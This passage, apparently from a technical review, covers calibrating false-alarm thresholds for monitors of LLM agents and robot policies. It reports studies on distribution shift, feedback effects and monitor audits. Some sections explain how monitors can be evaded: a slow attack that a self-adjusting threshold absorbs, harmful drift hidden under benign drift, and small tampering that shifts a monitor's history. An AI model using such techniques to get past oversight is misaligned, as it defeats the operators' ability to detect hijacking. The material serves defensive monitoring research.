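A new model, a new tool or a different mix of tasks can make future episodes unlike the calibration episodes. If password replacements rise from one episode in 50 to one in 10, the line at 16 gives false alarms in 5% of all episodes instead of 1%, even though the agent behaves as before on each task. If an update raises the benign mean from 0.10 to 0.12, a calibrated line at 3.6 gives false alarms in about two thirds of benign episodes, while Kolmogorov's line at 14.1 gives practically none.

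The monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* also takes its threshold from the maxima of healthy runs. After a switch to another model, 75% of healthy runs triggered it. The paper recommends collecting healthy runs under the exact conditions of use, including the tools, the response times and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. An operator who changes any of these needs new calibration episodes.

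Wrong labels can make the threshold too high or too low. With 299 episodes, the threshold is the highest maximum. If one of them is an unnoticed hijacked episode with scores averaging 0.30, the threshold rises to about 40 and the monitor misses about half of all attacks of the same kind. With 1,000 episodes, the threshold is the fifth-highest maximum, so it takes five such mistakes to raise it that far. The opposite error is to discard harmless episodes because they look suspicious. If the operator removes the 2% of benign episodes with the highest sums and then calibrates for a 1% limit on the rest, the true false-alarm probability is about 3%.

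Very low limits need a lot of data. A limit of 0.01% requires 9,999 episodes under the average rule and 29,956 under the rule with 95% confidence. An operator with fewer episodes could fit a curve to the highest maxima and extend it, but the limit would then depend on the curve's shape where there are no observations. Gao avoids this extrapolation and leaves the alarm off when there are too few episodes.

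## How well have false-alarm limits held when tested?

Calibrated limits have mostly held when the calibration runs and the test runs came from the same agent and the same kind of task. They failed when the model or task changed, and when the alarm signal altered what the agent did. Limits that combined Ville's inequality with estimated likelihoods also failed in several tests. Most of these experiments tested the detection of wrong answers, not misconduct, and allowed false alarms in 5% to 50% of good runs. None tested a threshold from Kolmogorov's inequality.

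### Runs that end in a wrong answer

Sadhuka and colleagues tested their calibrated likelihood ratio on six sets of questions. Three were sets of mathematics problems. The others were medical exam questions, general exam questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Two of the three agents called tools, and after each call Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the chance that the run would succeed. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step while a smaller model scored each step. The researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

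On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the results were as follows.

| Method | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failed runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, calibrated line | 31% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio, line from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated line | 12% | 36% |
| Verifier's score, alarm below a 40% chance of success | 60% | 84% |

Both methods with a calibrated line stayed within the limit. The likelihood ratio detected more than twice as many failures as the plain score, but the plain score left most of its false-alarm allowance unused. One possible reason is that language models tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, so many runs share the same lowest score and no line can separate them.

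Sadhuka and colleagues also tried correcting the verifier's probabilities so that, for example, 70% of runs with a score of 0.7 succeed. This did not keep false alarms within the limit either. With the threshold from Ville's inequality, false alarms were only just over the limit on HotpotQA. They also exceeded the limits on MATH, AIME and MMLU-Pro, but not on GSM8k or MedQA. The researchers think errors in the estimated likelihoods caused the excess.

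Stopping bad runs early saves computation, but false alarms stop runs that would have produced correct answers. On MATH, the calibrated ratio kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. That is a small gain, because skipping 16% of the problems at random would keep about 84% of the accuracy with about 84% of the tokens. On the best dataset, the method kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

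### One threshold against a sequential test

Schirmer and colleagues compared this method with a single calibrated threshold on the latest score. They used MATH problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral 7B solved 26%. A separate model scored every reasoning step, and four monitors used the same scores. Two applied a single threshold, one with a false-alarm limit that holds on average and one with a limit that holds with high confidence. The other two used the likelihood ratio, one with a calibrated line and one with a line from Ville's inequality.

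Three of the monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits throughout. The one based on Ville's inequality exceeded its limit on Mistral when the limit was 5% or 10%. At such strict limits it also detected more wrong answers than any other monitor, but part of that advantage came from the extra false alarms.

With high-confidence limits, the single threshold detected about as many wrong answers as the calibrated ratio and raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, whose ratio usually gave earlier alarms than a calibrated threshold on the plain score. On HotpotQA, for instance, the ratio needed 3.2 steps on average and the plain score needed 4.3. The studies used different scoring models and may have measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor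 that also catches some late failures looks slower.

Score quality mattered more than the choice between these methods. When the researchers replaced the scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to around 50%.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested harmful output. One dataset contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and the other contains single answers to harmful and harmless requests. All four monitors stayed within their false-alarm limits on both. They caught almost all harmful output in the single answers, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, but less than 80% in the conversations. Harmful output is closer to misconduct than wrong answers are, but these tests cover what a model writes, not what an agent does with tools over many steps.

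High detection figures can also come from run length. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their simulator ends an episode when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run to a time limit. Successful episodes had a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28. A longer episode has more chances to produce a high score, so the maximum score separates failures from successes even if the score contains no other information.

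They measured this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a random failed episode scores higher than a random successful one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. One of their scores reached 0.836 over whole episodes but only 0.480 over the first five planning steps. This effect can make a monitor look much better at early detection than it is, though it doesn't break a false-alarm limit.

### A test on a coding agent

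In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the running example. They monitored a small coding agent, built on Ministral 3 8B, on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Their monitor learns yes-or-no rules from past runs, such as whether a tool call has failed and the agent has tried the same action before. A betting process then accumulates the answers, and the monitor may stop a run at any step from 50 to 500.

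The rules fired often even in successful runs, so the monitor bets against a firing rate of 78%. Its money is multiplied by about 1.07 on each step where a rule fires and by 0.77 on every other step. With a betting limit of 1%, the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100, which takes 73 firing steps in a row, or about 190 steps if the rules fire on 88% of them.

The researchers learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones. This saved 34% of the tokens, and 21.6% of the runs it left alone succeeded, compared with 18.3% without a monitor.

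The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, far above the betting limit of 1%. The total limit is higher than 1%, because the researchers let up to 10% of successful runs have a firing rate above the assumed level. If that level were known exactly, the total limit would be 11%. Learning it from data adds further terms to the limit, which depend on how much the rules change when the training runs change. With 22 successful runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%, so the test can't show whether an 11% limit held.

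### What the loose limits leave open

These results give little information about Kolmogorov's inequality at a 1% limit. For the 200-step episode, Kolmogorov's one-sided line would be at 1.7 and the bell-curve line at 1.2 with a 40% limit, compared with 14.07 and 3.6 with a 1% limit. A monitor could do well with Kolmogorov's line at 40% and still detect very little at 1%.

Confirming a 1% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence also takes at least 299 new benign episodes, the same number as calibration, and none of them may give a false alarm. Even if the true false-alarm probability is only 0.5%, a test of that size has only a 22% chance of passing.

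### Moving a monitor to another model or task

The 75% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier comes from a controlled comparison in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The monitor learned what healthy runs look like from an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, then scored runs from an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B with the same task, tools and kinds of planted failure. On the Llama agent, its scores barely separated failed runs from healthy ones (AUROC 0.527).

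A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but not improved the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUROC rose to 0.885 when the monitor learned from healthy Llama runs instead. An operator who changes the model may therefore have to refit the scores as well as the threshold.

Even small differences between calibration and test conditions mattered. In a test on naturally occurring failures, the monitor gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, even though the calibration runs used the same temperature setting.

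A monitor can also keep its ability to rank runs but detect very few failures. On 1,882 runs from another research project, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures at a false-alarm limit of 5%. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first error, so the CUSUM had little time to accumulate evidence.

The same study tested a simpler method that needs no threshold. A program uses the tool results the agent received to recompute the total the agent reports. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and gave false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. A further test on new runs, 64 of them healthy, also produced no false alarms. The method only works for tasks whose answers a program can recompute from the tool results.

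Li and colleagues found a similar failure when they changed only the tasks. They gave the robot policy several wordings of the same instruction and measured how much its proposed movements differed. A threshold meant to flag 10% of planning steps flagged 39% on another set of tasks, where the movements typically differed about twice as much. Half of all episodes then triggered a call for help.

### Calibrating on windows or on whole runs

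*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows what can go wrong when an operator treats parts of a run as separate examples. The paper's agent plans machine maintenance. A model uses the last 30 cycles of sensor data to predict how many cycles an engine has left, and a monitor compares each prediction with earlier ones. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle. If a prediction breaks this pattern, the sensors may have been tampered with, so the monitor sends the decision to a person.

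The researchers set the threshold in two ways, both with a target of 5%. In one, they ranked the scores of individual windows. In the other, they ran the monitor over whole engine histories and limited the average share of windows it flagged. They tested both thresholds on 10,196 untampered windows from 100 simulated aircraft engines.

| Monitor | Windows flagged, calibration per window | Windows flagged, calibration per engine |
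|---|---|---|
| Fixed physical range | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Comparison with the last 5 accepted predictions | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| Comparison with the last 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Comparison with the last 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also compares each prediction with past ones, but leaves rejected predictions out of that history. If the engine's predicted life has really changed, the monitor compares the next predictions with outdated values and may reject them too. When the monitor used five past predictions and was calibrated per window, one engine in ten lost at least a third of its windows this way.

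Calibration on whole engines includes these runs of rejections, because the researchers replay the complete monitor at every candidate threshold. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration runs, but only 50 engines were available, so the monitor never raised an alarm.

In simulations where calibration and test engines came from the same source, the monitor flagged 2.1% to 3.4% of windows on average. When the researchers calibrated on engines with smooth prediction errors and tested on engines that switched between operating conditions, the average rose to 4.0%, and one repetition reached 6.1%.

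These figures are shares of windows, not false-alarm probabilities per episode. An engine in this test has about 100 windows, so a rate of 2.7% means nearly three flagged windows per engine on average. An alarm that ended the episode at the first flag could interrupt most benign runs.

### When the alarm changes the agent's behaviour

An alarm that ends the episode can't affect its own false-alarm probability. Up to the first alarm, the agent behaves as it would without the monitor, so an operator can calibrate on runs recorded with the monitor switched off. This no longer holds if the signal slows the agent down, sends it a warning or makes it plan again.

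Li and colleagues measured the effect in a robot that normally carries out eight movements before it plans again. In the adaptive version, it replans after four movements when the wordings disagree somewhat, and after every movement when they disagree strongly. A threshold with a 10% target flagged 15.6% of planning steps in ordinary runs and 33.3% in adaptive ones. The excess in ordinary runs may come from differences between the calibration and test tasks. The excess in adaptive runs comes from the feedback, and it appeared within every task.

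The adaptive robot checks more often in exactly the situations where disagreement is high. Suppose that 15.6% of planning steps exceed the threshold on a fixed schedule, and that the adaptive robot makes 2.7 times as many checks in those situations. The share above the threshold is then

0.156 × 2.7 / (0.844 + 0.156 × 2.7) ≈ 0.33.

This matches the measured rate even though the robot is no more confused than before.

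Feedback can also change the coding agent's scores. Suppose the monitor sends a warning when the running sum reaches 3 and stops the episode at the Bernstein–Freedman line of 5.9. After a warning, a benign agent spends 20 steps checking its permissions, and its scores average 0.25 instead of 0.10. The extra 0.15 per step raises the sum from 3 to about 6. With independent scores, about 3.4% of benign episodes reach the warning, and most of those with at least 20 steps left would then cross the line. The false-alarm probability would exceed 1%, although the same line gives almost no false alarms without warnings.

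The theorems allow for feedback because the history can include the monitor's own warnings. But they require the mean benign score, given that history, to stay at or below the amount the monitor subtracts, and here the mean exceeds that amount after a warning. An operator who uses warnings should collect the calibration episodes with the warnings switched on.

Changing the threshold afterwards changes when the warnings come, which changes the episodes again. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration until the threshold and the robot's behaviour agree, or reweighting the calibration steps to match the adaptive runs. They tried neither, and claim the 10% limit only for a monitor that checks on a fixed schedule and doesn't affect the robot's movements.

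### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some monitors change their threshold continually to keep the alarm rate on target. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple version. Let q_t be the threshold on a single score at step t, α the target rate and g a small positive number called the gain. Let A_t be 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. After each step, the monitor sets

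q_{t+1} = q_t + g(A_t − α).

With α = 1% and g = 0.01, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.0001. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

number of alarms − αT = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/g.

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side stays bounded while T grows, so the alarm rate approaches 1%. This holds for any sequence of scores, whether the agent is benign or hijacked. The steady alarm rate is therefore a result of the update rule, not evidence that the agent is safe.

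Suppose an attacker takes over a long-running agent and raises all its scores by 0.20. The threshold also rises by 0.20, which takes about 0.20/0.01 = 20 extra alarms. After that, the alarm rate returns to 1%, even if the attack lasts for another million steps.

A slow attack produces the same 20 extra alarms but spreads them out. If the scores rise by 0.00001 per step, they take 20,000 steps to rise by 0.20. The alarm rate during that time is 1.1% instead of 1%, so the operator sees about 220 alarms instead of the usual 200. If alarms were independent, the usual count would have a standard deviation of about 14, so the operator would probably ignore the difference.

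Atarmla shows that the usual standard deviation for the number of alarms is wrong here, because each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next one less likely. In this example, with bell-shaped scores that have a standard deviation of 0.10, the true standard deviation of the alarm count is only about 2, so 20 extra alarms are very noticeable. The formula was accurate to within 3% in his simulations. The operator could also watch the threshold, since its rise of 0.20 gives the same information as the 20 extra alarms.

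But a rising threshold may also have a harmless cause, such as a gradual change in the agent's tasks. Suppose the operator wants to tolerate any benign drift of up to v per step in either direction. Atarmla proves that no monitor can then reliably detect a harmful drift of up to 2v per step. If benign work drifts downwards by v while an attack pushes the scores up by 2v, the scores rise by v per step, just as they could under benign drift alone, so the chance of an alarm is no higher than the false-alarm limit. The result also applies to betting processes.

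Arunkumar and colleagues found this weakness in their own monitor, which doesn't adjust its threshold but compares each prediction with earlier ones that it accepted. An attacker who knew how the monitor worked and tampered with a single reading could make the system order needless urgent maintenance in 4.6% of the windows from healthy engines. An idealised attacker who tampered with every reading, always by an amount small enough for the monitor to accept, could do so in 63.8%, because each accepted reading shifted the history used to check the next one.

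### How many alarms are real?

When harmful episodes are rare, almost all alarms can be false even if the false-alarm limit holds. If one episode in 10,000 is harmful, the earlier monitor, with a 1% false-alarm probability and 80% detection, raises about 100 false alarms and 0.8 true ones per 10,000 episodes, so only about 0.8% of its alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm probability would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in 12,500 benign episodes. Setting a threshold that meets this limit with 95% confidence takes more than 37,000 benign episodes.

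A second check on each alarm helps remove false ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when judging agent runs, caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. If those rates applied here, and Gemini's mistakes were independent of the monitor's, the second check would leave about 5 false alarms and 0.44 true ones. The share of true alarms would rise to about 8%, but the monitor and second check together would catch only 44% of harmful episodes.

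*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the false alarms of three published safety monitors on two datasets of recorded, labeled agent runs, in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Of 510 alarms, 239 (47%) came from safe runs. The share ranged from 39% to 58% across the four combinations.

This figure isn't comparable to the 99% in the calculation above, because test collections include many unsafe runs so that researchers can measure detection. Harmful episodes may be very rare in real use, in which case a much larger share of the same monitors' alarms would be false. The audit also doesn't show whether any limit held, because it measures the share of alarms that are false rather than the false-alarm probability per benign episode.

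The audit does show that raising the thresholds of these monitors would help little. Among the runs that triggered an alarm, safe and unsafe ones had similar scores. Of the 27 alarms with the lowest risk scores, 12 were false, compared with about 13 expected in a random choice of 27. A higher threshold would therefore remove nearly the same fraction of true alarms as of false ones.

Yan and colleagues then trained a separate model to find likely false alarms, using 40 known-safe runs per combination. Of the 27 alarms it ranked most likely to be false, about 23 were. The rest came from unsafe runs, which an operator would have missed by dismissing all 27 without review.
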